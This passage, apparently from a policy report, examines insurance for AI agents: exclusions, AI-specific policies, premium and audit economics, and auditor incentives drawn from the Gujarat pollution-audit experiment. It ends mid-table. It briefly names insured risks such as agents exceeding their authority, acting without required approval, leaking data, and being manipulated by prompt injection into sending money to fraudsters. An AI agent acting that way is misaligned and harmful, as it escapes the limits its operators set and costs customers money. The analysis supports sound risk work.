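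Competition may be slowing insurers' adoption of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive now that almost every business uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to keep covering AI losses and charge higher premiums.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion would hurt the hypothetical vendor far more than Verisk's would. Berkley wrote it for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies, which pay for financial losses. It excludes claims connected with any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. It also excludes claims over what a company said about its AI and over alleged violations of AI laws. Berkley's definition of AI starts from "any machine-based system" and is not limited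 to systems that create content.

For a company that sells only an AI agent, professional liability insurance with this exclusion would be nearly worthless, because almost any client complaint would involve AI. An accountant who used AI to check a tax return might also have trouble getting a claim paid. Carrier Management reports that the exclusion even applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that somebody else made with AI.

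Leung and colleagues compared the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. They coded Berkley's exclusion as removing cover for 39 threats and Verisk's as removing it for only three. The gap partly reflects their cautious method. They counted only the threats that Verisk's wording captured directly, and they expect insurers to apply the exclusion more widely in practice.

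Other insurers have written similar language. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI.

The vendor should also check when an exclusion starts to apply. Many general liability policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues later. Professional liability policies usually cover claims that arrive during the policy year, even if the mistake was older. A vendor that renews its professional policy in January with a new AI exclusion could therefore lose cover for a mistake its agent made in November.

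### Policies written for AI

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 through its aiSure product. A vendor guarantees its customers that the AI will perform to a certain level, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes if the AI falls short. For example, the invented vendor might guarantee at most 50 costly errors in a year and promise the bank $4,000 for each one above that. If an update caused 80 errors, the vendor would owe $120,000 and could claim it from Munich Re, subject to the policy's terms. Nobody would have to prove negligence, but the policy would not cover a lawsuit about anything the guarantee left out.

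Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a separate AI liability policy for small businesses in mid-March 2026, according to Leung and colleagues.

Armilla sells liability insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. Armilla AI (2026) lists what can trigger its policy, including third parties' financial losses from invented or inaccurate answers, an agent's improper use of tools, harmful output, and data leaks that do not involve a breach. The policy also covers some property damage and some regulatory fines. Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it, and checks the client's risk management against international standards, Newsmax reports. Armilla turns down medical diagnostics and mental health applications.

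Testudo, which also sells through Lloyd's, planned to launch with cover for much the same losses, including financial losses from AI errors, but without "invasive, time-consuming audits", in Independent Agent's words. It planned to insure only companies that use generative AI from a vendor. It would not yet insure the vendors themselves, because it reasoned that they could buy professional liability insurance for technology companies. If insurers add broad AI exclusions to those policies, that reasoning will no longer hold.

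AIUC arranges insurance for AI agents that have its AIUC-1 certificate. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that such a policy could cover, for example, losses from a sales agent that exposes personal data or a finance assistant that misquotes tax information.

Cowbell will sell a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy is triggered by an "AI Incident", which includes an AI agent exceeding its authority, acting without required approval, exposing data or giving inaccurate answers. The policy can pay some of the business's own costs, such as money a manipulated agent sent to a fraudster or usage charges an agent ran up while stuck in a loop.

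Cowbell's coverage of customers' financial losses is less clear. Insurance Journal lists liability claims over discrimination, copyright and trademarks, bodily injury and property damage. Yet *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports an example from Cowbell in which a bookkeeper's AI agent files tax returns at outdated rates and clients sue over the penalties. A buyer should ask which part of the policy would cover that claim.

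| Policy | Limit | Test before cover | Could the invented vendor buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Within a market range of $2 million to $50 million | Munich Re evaluates the AI | Yes, if it guarantees a level of performance |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million | Armilla tests the model and reviews risk management | Yes |
| Testudo | None given in its launch plans | No audit | No |
| AIUC's partner insurers | Up to $50 million | AIUC-1 audit | Yes, once certified |
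| Cowbell | None given at launch | No test announced, but underwriters assess monitoring, autonomy and governance | Perhaps, though the policy is for businesses that use agents |

The market range in the table comes from PYMNTS, which also reports premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Some insurers have instead written AI into their existing products. CFC did this in seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. Cowbell (2026) had added AI incidents in April to a cyber policy for larger companies, with limits of up to $10 million. Explicit AI wording can settle a dispute in the policyholder's favour, but Fenwick warns that a list of covered AI scenarios may narrow the cover, because the insurer can refuse a claim for a scenario that is not on the list.

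Product pages also don't show what an insurer will pay. Leung and colleagues compared public material on AI insurance with a list of 55 threats. They counted 44 as covered by AIUC's insurance, 30 by Armilla's, 22 by Testudo's and 12 by aiSure. A threat counted if the material named it or used a description broad enough to include it, and they treat the results as upper bounds. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, the black-box exclusion could remove most of the cover for an agent built on a large language model, because even the model's developer cannot fully explain its answers.

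### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first to obtain insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of ElevenLabs' voice agents when its customers use them. The certification process had tested the company's system against more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including invented answers and prompt injection.

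ElevenLabs said the certificate had allowed "leading insurers" to offer AI-specific cover for the first time. InsurTech Insights does not name the insurer that carries the risk, or give the policy's limit, deductible or exclusions. The announcement is therefore good evidence that at least one insurer accepted the certificate, but weak evidence of how much money that insurer would risk. Rune Kvist of AIUC said insurers were very confident in the approach, but his company sells the certificate.

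The missing terms matter because ElevenLabs' customers had created over three million agents on its platform for support, sales, scheduling and other work. That is about 600 agents for every simulation, so the tests could only have examined safeguards that many agents share. Even a limit of $50 million, the largest figure given for AIUC's insurance, would come to about $17 per agent. Very few agents will cause a claim in any one year, so this might be plenty for isolated mistakes, but it would be too little if a platform fault affected a large share of the agents at once.

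A bank that used one of these agents would also need to know whom the policy protects. If the policy insures only ElevenLabs, it makes ElevenLabs better able to pay what it owes the bank. It would not cover the bank's own losses directly unless it also named customers as insured parties.

### How much demand there is

The insurance industry has produced much of the evidence about demand for AI cover. The Geneva Association, a think tank whose members are insurance companies, surveyed 600 business insurance buyers in six countries for *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025). More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Real demand is probably lower, because people who say they would buy something often don't once they see the price and the exclusions.

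Forecasts of the market's size are more speculative. The consultancy Deloitte projects that annual AI insurance premiums will reach up to $4.8 billion worldwide by 2032, and Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance business, thinks the market could outgrow cyber insurance, Newsmax reports. Sellers also cite a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, a figure from a study by the broker Gallagher that used Testudo's data. The figure counts lawsuits, many of them over copyright, patents or privacy, so it is a poor guide to how often a customer-service agent will cost its vendor money.

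Insurers' views of the risk differ. Von Gablenz says that no technical fix can fully prevent AI errors, because any statistical model has some uncertainty, but Munich Re sells cover for them anyway. The Geneva Association's 2025 assessment was more pessimistic. According to CSIS's summary, generative AI fails outright on three of the nine standard criteria for an insurable risk, because insurers do not know how large or how frequent losses could be and cannot see how their customers use AI. Armilla and AIUC hope to fix at least the last of these problems with tests.

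### Three losses for the invented vendor

Suppose the hypothetical vendor has general liability, professional liability and cyber insurance, each with a deductible of $10,000 per claim. The table shows how those policies would probably apply to three losses, and how an exclusion or a new AI insurance policy would change the result. The actual outcome would depend on the policy wording.

| Loss | Old policies, silent on AI | Verisk exclusion in the general liability policy | Berkley-style exclusion in the professional policy | New AI liability policy |
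|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund promises | Professional policy probably pays | No change | Probably nothing | Probably pays |
| Data leak | Cyber policy probably pays if someone broke in, but otherwise unclear | Little change | Cyber policy still pays for a break-in | Probably pays, even without a break-in |
| Fault in the underlying model | Professional policy probably pays what the vendor owes | No change for financial losses | Probably nothing | Probably pays, if the policy covers that model |

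**Wrong refund promises.** A fault leads the agent to promise refunds to 20 customers who are not entitled to them. The bank honours the promises and claims $4,000 for each one from the vendor, $80,000 in total. If the professional liability insurer treats the promises as one claim, it pays $70,000 after the $10,000 deductible. If it treats them as 20 claims, it pays nothing, because each is smaller than the deductible. Policies often group related mistakes together, but the vendor should check the wording of both traditional and AI policies.

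A professional liability insurer may also refuse the claim if the vendor promised in its contract with the bank to pay for every wrong refund, even when it had not been careless. Many policies exclude liability that exists only because the policyholder agreed to it. The vendor would then need a product like aiSure, which insures this kind of promise.

In a **data leak**, the agent reads one customer's account details to another. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, but cyber policies often require unauthorised access to a computer system, and the agent may have disclosed the information without any such access. If a fraudster tricked the agent with a prompt injection, the vendor could argue that this was unauthorised access, but the insurer might disagree.

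Chaucer and Armilla sell a pair of policies meant to settle in advance which insurer pays. Chaucer's cyber and technology policy, with a limit of $10 million, covers losses from breaches and failed services. Armilla's AI policy, with a limit of at least $25 million, covers losses when the AI misbehaves without any cyber event. If a loss involves both a cyber event and AI misbehavior, the insurers divide the claim according to agreed rules. The vendor may pay more for two policies than for one, but each insurer has less room to argue that the other should pay.

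**A fault in the underlying model.** In the earlier example, a flaw in the model cost the bank $1 million, and a liability cap limited the vendor's share to $100,000. The vendor's insurer would pay $90,000 after the deductible, and could then normally pursue the model provider for the $30,000 the vendor was entitled to recover. The bank would still bear $900,000 of the loss, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. To benefit more from the vendor's insurance, the bank would have to negotiate a higher cap. Insurance may help the sale most by letting a vendor with $1 million of cover afford to agree to one.

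An AI policy that covers only a declared model might not pay if the provider has since replaced that model with a new version. Because the vendor may not control when updates happen, it should ask its insurer how to report them.

The shared fault is a much bigger problem for the insurer. If it had sold the same cover to 500 vendors that built on this model, it could owe $45 million at once, after collecting only $2.5 million in premiums that year at an illustrative $5,000 each. This is accumulation risk, in which one cause produces losses for many policyholders at the same time. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company but cannot price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers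 such combined losses. Trout and colleagues expect the most extreme AI risks to need special arrangements, such as catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

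## How audit results can change the price of insurance

An insurer has to quote the invented vendor a price before seeing any claims. Nearly everything it knows about the agent at that point comes from the vendor, so an outside audit could change the price a lot. The effect depends on how much the insurer learns from the results and whether it has a reason to act on them.

### From application to renewal

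An underwriter, who decides whether an insurer should accept a risk and at what price, starts by looking at what the agent does. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or takes them, how closely people oversee it, and how open-ended its work is. The bank's agent would worry an underwriter because it talks to the public and issues refunds. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

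The underwriter then asks about the people in charge. Trout and colleagues think this is some of the most useful information, such as whether the person responsible for AI risk can explain the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three risky things: process untrusted input, read private data, and communicate externally or make significant changes. The bank's agent reads customers' messages, sees their accounts and sends refunds, so it breaks the rule, and the vendor would need to explain what compensates for the added risk.

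The underwriter then looks at the controls, and may want version histories, access settings, incident logs and figures on how often staff override the agent. Pragati Awasthi of Drexel University adds to this list an inventory of the company's models and an incident plan specific to AI. She said in ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* that governance existing only on paper "won't satisfy a serious underwriter".

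Many underwriters are probably less demanding than this. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium*, an advertisement for AI governance software, describes AI underwriting as "largely questionnaire-driven and subjective". Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and an audit replaces some of their answers with evidence.

Performance evaluations, which put the agent through its ordinary work, help insurers estimate how often it fails, and red teaming helps them estimate how bad a failure could get. Trout and colleagues also recommend chaos testing for systems in which several agents work together. Testers deliberately corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others contain the damage or spread it. Benchmarks, which put the same questions to many models, are useful for comparing models but less useful for pricing coverage for one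 bank's agent.

The underwriter can then refuse cover, attach conditions such as a cap on refunds, exclude certain losses, or quote a price. Trout and colleagues want the checks to continue after the sale, on a schedule much like AIUC-1's. They suggest two rounds of audit with time for repairs in between. A vendor that fixes its faults would keep its terms, and one that doesn't would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. If the premium is set for a year, though, a vendor that improves its agent in March may have to wait until a January renewal for a lower price.

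### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the price:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an error, probability is the chance of an error in one conversation, and exposure is the number of conversations a year. For the invented vendor, their product is $4,000 × 1/20,000 × 1,000,000, or $200,000 a year. The three factors adjust that amount for the agent's design, its industry and accumulation risk. Suppose the insurer sets them at 0.9 for reasonable safeguards, 1.2 for banking and 1.25 for accumulation, and wants a 25% margin. All of these figures are illustrative.

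| | Before the audit | If the insurer believes the error rate has halved |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| After the three factors | $270,000 | $135,000 |
| Premium with a 25% margin | $360,000 | $180,000 |

The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses, such as brokers' commissions, salaries, claims handling and the cost of testing the agent. If these took 30% of the premium and the insurer still wanted 25% as profit, it would have to charge $600,000 ($270,000 divided by 0.45).

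There is no term for a deductible either, so the $360,000 is based on the insurer paying for every error in full. With a deductible of $10,000 per claim, the vendor would pay for most $4,000 errors itself, so the premium should be much lower. A vendor that could afford its small losses would be sensible to choose the deductible, since full cover costs $1.80 for each $1 of expected loss.

Multiplying the factors together also slightly overstates the audit's effect on the premium. In the table, halving the vendor's error rate also halves the charge for accumulation risk, but an audit of one vendor does not make a fault in a widely used model any less likely. If the accumulation charge stayed the same in dollars, the premium would fall to $216,000, a discount of 40% instead of 50%.

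For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. An insurer that did so could drop the 1.25 factor and charge the unaudited vendor $288,000. The exclusion would be hard to apply, because someone has to work out whether the model or the vendor's set-up caused an error. Trout and colleagues say that finding the cause is often impossible without proper logs.

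### When a discount covers the audit

The premium discount alone covers the cost of the $60,000 audit only if it exceeds 16.7% of the $360,000 premium. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and about 40% in nuclear insurance.

| Discount | Saving on the premium | Left after paying for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $36,000 | −$24,000 |
| 16.7% | $60,000 | $0 |
| 25%, the most reported in cyber | $90,000 | $30,000 |
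| 40%, about the most reported in nuclear | $144,000 | $84,000 |
| 50%, if the insurer fully credits the halved error rate | $180,000 | $120,000 |

Both reported discounts are maximums, and neither cyber nor nuclear insurance closely resembles insurance for AI. Cyber insurers give discounts for precautions such as good backups and multi-factor authentication, which are much easier to verify than a claim that a company's AI agent errs once in 40,000 conversations. Nuclear insurers base their discounts on engineering safety reports, which are more like AI audits, but the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, and they are not updated every few months as AI systems are.

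The break-even discount is the cost of the audit divided by the annual premium, so it is much higher for small vendors, whose premiums are lower. At a 25% discount, a vendor would have to pay at least $240,000 a year in premiums to recover the cost of a $60,000 audit within a year. A start-up that pays $20,000 a year would not recover that cost in a year even if its insurance became free. For most small vendors, a lower premium can only cover part of the cost of an audit that they buy mainly to win sales or prevent errors.

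### What insurers have advertised

No insurer seems to have published a discount for AI systems that pass an audit. The only figure on offer comes from Kovrr, which advertises "up to" 20% off AI insurance for companies that use its software, not for companies that pass an outside audit. The full 20% would save $72,000 on a hypothetical $360,000 premium, but Kovrr doesn't name an insurer or give a schedule of rates.

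Other sellers are vaguer about the discount. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) tells companies certified through its partner A-LIGN that they have "the potential to qualify for preferential terms". *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary on the OECD's website, likewise says that insurers could "potentially" reward good governance with lower premiums. No one has published the size of the discount, but it is already used as a sales argument. Armilla's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* tells sellers of testing and governance tools that lower premiums will make their products a "strategic necessity for the CFO".

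AIUC updates its prices after quarterly retests, according to *Why You Should Join*, which gives no figures. Only certified companies can buy the insurance, so a discount for AIUC's certificate would be difficult to calculate without a price for uncertified companies.

At present, the clearest reward for passing an audit is being able to get cover at all. ElevenLabs, for example, got its policy by passing an audit and did not announce a premium. Armilla (2025) evaluated and insured a model that the vendor MKIII sells to credit unions for loan decisions. The credit unions get a contractual guarantee of the model's performance, which probably helps MKIII's sales more than a cheaper policy would. According to ITPro, Gartner predicts that by 2030 insurers will require strong AI risk controls before they offer cover.

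Insurers may well be giving discounts privately, since they often negotiate large business policies one at a time. The vendor could find out by asking for two quotes before it buys the audit, one with a certificate and one without. In property insurance, the Insurance Services Office scores American communities' fire protection on a 105.5-point scale, and insurers use the scores to set premiums. Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents, based on the agents' safeguards, monitoring and test results. If insurers published how much each point lowered the premium, the vendor could compare the saving with the auditor's fee in advance.

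### Why a good result may not lower the price

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from. CSIS gives examples of losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars in the Air Canada case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The range is a little misleading because it mixes very different events, including a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup. Trout and colleagues suggest that an insurer pricing an AI customer-service agent could get a better estimate from the cost of human employees' mistakes. The insurer would still know little about the rare, very large losses that the vendor most needs to insure against.

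Trout and colleagues write that useful data from a claim can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. The vendor might change its model several times in that period, so the data may be out of date when they arrive. This is their main argument for basing prices on tests, which examine the current agent.

Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, makes a stronger claim for tests. He said his company could project a model's probability of failure without years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). This is plausible for a model that errs often, such as one that misjudges 3% of loan applications, because a few thousand test cases would measure that rate well. It is much less plausible for the hypothetical agent's rare errors.

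Suppose the insurer thinks the agent is equally likely to have the audited or the unaudited error rate, and so would charge the average of the two premiums, $270,000. As explained earlier, 5,000 test conversations without a costly error raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 53%. The premium should then fall to about $264,000, a discount of 2%. Passing the test of 390,000 conversations would justify a premium of about $191,000, but that test would cost more.

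Most of a discount would therefore have to be based on the controls. Controls that limit the size of a loss are the easiest for an insurer to credit, because an auditor can test them directly, for example by reading the configuration of a refund cap and then trying to exceed it. If a cap cut the average cost of an error from $4,000 to $2,800, the $360,000 premium would fall by 30%, to $252,000, without anyone having to measure the error rate.

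Munich Re avoids part of the problem with its aiSure product, where whether the insurer pays depends largely on the AI's measured performance. Munich Re has to estimate how often the AI will miss a target, but not how many customers will sue or what a jury will award them.

Competition between insurers can remove a vendor's financial incentive to fix its agent, even when the audit's tests are good. With a full discount, the audited vendor pays $180,000 a year for insurance and $60,000 for the audit, a total of $240,000. If a rival insurer offers cover for $220,000 without an audit, the vendor saves $20,000 by switching and leaving its agent unrepaired. By the formula, the rival is charging too little, but insurers sometimes accept low prices to gain customers. Something similar seems to have happened in cyber insurance. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded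 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and required little security.

### Why an insurer may not want to audit

Even an insurer that could measure safety well might not want to pay for the measurement. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) gives a formal model of why. In the model, a professional firm, such as a radiology practice, uses AI and relies on its staff to catch the AI's mistakes. Clients cannot see whether the staff are still good at this. A competent firm can show that its staff are by promising to pay damages for any mistake that gets through, since it expects to pay less often than an incompetent firm would. An insurer covers part of those damages and can audit the firm.

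The audit has a precision *q*, which is the chance that it reveals how competent the firm is. If it reveals nothing, the insurer charges a standard rate. Under what insurers call class rating, that rate reflects the average firm in the profession, so a competent firm overpays. The insurer's expected margin on a competent firm is:

Margin = *tD*(1 − *r*) × [*λx* + (1 + *λ*)(1 − *q*)(*x̄* − *x*)]

Here *t* is the probability that the AI makes a mistake that a client could prove if nobody caught it, *D* is the promised payment, and 1 − *r* is the insurer's share of it. The insurer adds a markup of *λ* to expected losses. A competent firm misses a share *x* of the AI's mistakes, and the average firm misses a larger share, *x̄*. The last part of the formula is the overcharge, which shrinks as *q* rises. With Bauer's illustrative numbers, a perfect audit would remove about nine-tenths of the insurer's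 margin. An audit would therefore cost the insurer money and reduce its earnings, so the insurer chooses *q* = 0 if the decision is left to it.

Some auditing would make the firm and the insurer better off together, because it makes the firm's promise convincing for a wider range of jobs. Clients gain too, but the insurer does not collect that gain, so the best audit precision for society is at least as high as the best for the firm and the insurer together. Both are above zero, but in Bauer's example they are only 0.080 for society and 0.065 for the firm and the insurer. The model therefore shows that insurers audit too little without showing that they should audit a lot.

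The range of jobs for which a single promise can distinguish competent firms from incompetent ones depends on the firm's own capital plus (1 + *λ*)*q* times the insurer's capital. If *q* is zero, the insurer's capital adds nothing to the range. A vendor's $50 million policy may reassure the bank that someone can pay, but it is poor evidence that the agent is safe if the insurer never examined the agent.

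The results depend on strong assumptions. There are two kinds of firm and one standard promise, and the insurer sets its terms before the firm learns which kind it is. The insurer cannot turn applicants away, pays for the audit and keeps the findings private. Most importantly, incompetent firms never make the promise in the outcome Bauer studies, so the insurer has no incompetent customers for an audit to identify.

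Auditing customers can leave an insurer's total income from premiums unchanged. Suppose an insurer charges every AI vendor $270,000, but half are careful and should pay $180,000, while the rest are careless and should pay $360,000. If the insurer audits them all, it can charge each careless vendor $90,000 more but must charge each careful one $90,000 less. If nobody leaves, these changes cancel out, and the insurer is worse off by the cost of the audits.

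But the careful vendors may leave if a competitor audits them and offers them a premium of $180,000. The risk of losing good customers is probably the best commercial reason for an insurer to audit, and Bauer leaves this kind of competition for later work. The model is also about human skill, and nobody has tested it on insurers' data. It is most useful for explaining why insurers might prefer the customer to buy the audit, as AIUC's customers do. Bauer proposes a disclosure standard for insurers' checks, so that the firms that benefit from careful underwriting can see it and pay for it.

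### Four proposals from CSIS

In his CSIS paper, Gregory Allen argues that the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 market participants, the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collected little data on this. Allen expects the other obstacles to become easier to fix once insurers can check what customers tell them. One of his four proposals is to license independent verification organisations. Fathom, which funded the work, developed the idea of such organisations.

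| Proposal | What it might change for the invented vendor |
|---|---|
| A national database of AI incidents at NIST | Better estimates of severity and probability |
| A working group of state insurance commissioners and federal agencies | Clearer policies, with no direct effect on the price |
| A federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses | A lower accumulation factor |
| Licensed verification organisations, and standards for them to check against | A more credible error rate and system factor |

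The database would have two parts. The first, which Trout and colleagues also suggest, is a voluntary, anonymised scheme for ordinary incidents, with some legal protection for companies that report. The second is a legal requirement to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Allen would build the database first, because the other proposals need its data.

The working group would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and identify what American businesses can no longer insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of insurance covers AI, excludes it or does not mention it.

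Allen models the backstop on the American system for nuclear accidents, in which the operator's insurance pays first, then the industry, then the government. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version in which about $500 million of private insurance would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the backstop let the insurer stop applying its accumulation factor of 1.25, the hypothetical premium would fall from $360,000 to $288,000, even though the agent would be no safer. Allen wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but wait for loss data before setting its terms.

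The verification proposal is the most closely connected to audits. A licence alone would not require insurers to charge less, but Allen suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage them to offer lower premiums or restore cover for verified systems. That would give vendors something close to a published discount, which they lack today.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argue that fears about AI's insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as one did for cyber insurance. Allen replies that three of his proposals mostly provide information, which would help that market develop faster, and that a government backstop would cost nothing if nobody needed it. His reply is stronger for those three proposals than for the backstop, because insurers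 and developers who expect a government rescue could take more risk even if the backstop is never used.

Insurers also could not price a policy from an incident database alone. If the database recorded 500 wrong refunds by customer-service agents, an insurer would still need to know how many conversations the agents had held to calculate an error rate. Trout and colleagues add that public incident databases rarely give the exact cost of an incident. Insurers would need cost figures from their own claims and usage figures from another source.

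### Usage data from model providers

Model providers already have much of the usage data. Each time the hypothetical agent answers a customer, it sends a request to the provider's model, so the provider can count the requests and see which version handled them. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get usage data from providers and cloud companies, much as some car insurers collect data on how their customers drive. Some cyber insurers already have similar arrangements with cloud companies.

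The simplest use of audit results is to measure exposure, meaning how much work a company's agents do. Insurers usually estimate this from the company's size or revenue, which is a crude guide. If the vendor's agent held 500,000 conversations in a year instead of 1,000,000, the premium under the formula would be $180,000. Halving the agent's error rate would give the same premium, but having fewer conversations lowers the premium without making the agent safer.

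The data could also show whether the agent has changed since its audit. A provider might report that the vendor had switched off a content filter, moved to a new model version or given the agent a new tool, or that the agent had begun to give financial advice as well as answer questions about fees. The insurer could then ask for a retest that week instead of waiting for the next quarter. Records of the agent's actions could also show whether a person approves large refunds, as the vendor promised in its application.

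Providers cannot see everything the insurer needs. A log may show that the agent sent a $4,000 refund, but not whether the customer was entitled to it, so the insurer would still need the bank's records of complaints and corrections. If a vendor runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there may be no provider to ask. The bank would also have good reason to object to an insurer receiving its customers' conversations, so Trout and colleagues suggest using anonymised totals for what the agents say.

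After a large loss, the insurer may want to know whether the model or the vendor's set-up was at fault. The model provider holds some of the best evidence but could be the company that has to pay, so a vendor should keep its own logs. The policy should also state what data the insurer may collect and whether it may use that data to raise the premium before renewal. Otherwise, the insurer could use a record that a filter was off for two days as a reason to refuse a claim.

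## Who pays the auditor, and what that does to the audit

If an insurer leaves a vendor to buy its own audit, the vendor chooses the auditor whose findings will affect its premium. The bank relies on the same auditor. The insurer and the bank would both benefit from a strict audit, but the vendor pays for it and wants to pass.

### How strict auditors lose business

Suppose an auditor has 40 clients like the invented vendor and makes a profit of $10,000 a year on each. It finds that one client's agent can exceed its refund cap, and the client asks it to overlook the fault because a large customer is waiting for the certificate. If the auditor refuses, it may lose the client and $10,000 a year. If it agrees and is found out, it may lose its accreditation and perhaps five years of profit from all 40 clients, or $2 million. With these illustrative figures, an auditor that cared only about money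 would agree if the chance of discovery were below 0.5%.

Most auditors care about more than money, but strict ones can lose business even if no client asks for a false report. Clients choose auditors partly on speed and price, and an auditor who asks fewer questions is quicker and cheaper.

Credit ratings are the usual precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold bundles of debt and paid agencies to rate them, and investors relied on the ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the resulting bias. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these bundles more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies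 it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings. That made it harder for a bank to withhold the fee over a disappointing rating, but the bank still chose the agency.

### The experiment in Gujarat

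The studies of credit ratings compare existing arrangements, so other differences between the agencies might explain the results. Duflo and colleagues instead ran a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits. The plants in the experiment hired private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around $800. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking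 all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 in the first year, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
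- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit.

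| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

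About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

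The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. If customers ignore a bad audit report on an AI agent, the vendor likewise has little reason to fix the agent.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They think the reforms reinforce each other. For example, an auditor might keep a higher fee without doing better work, and if clients still choose their auditors, an auditor can profit from a reputation for leniency despite the rechecks.

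Extra inspections seem to have done less. In a separate part of the project, the researchers raised government inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. A preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) found more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution.

The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, by the researchers' tentative estimate. They lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors. Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI agent's rare mistakes. But the experiment is strong evidence that certified auditors can mislead on a large scale when their clients choose and pay them, and that different incentives can quickly change this.

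AI audits have few of the features that the researchers introduced.

| | Reformed system in Gujarat | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
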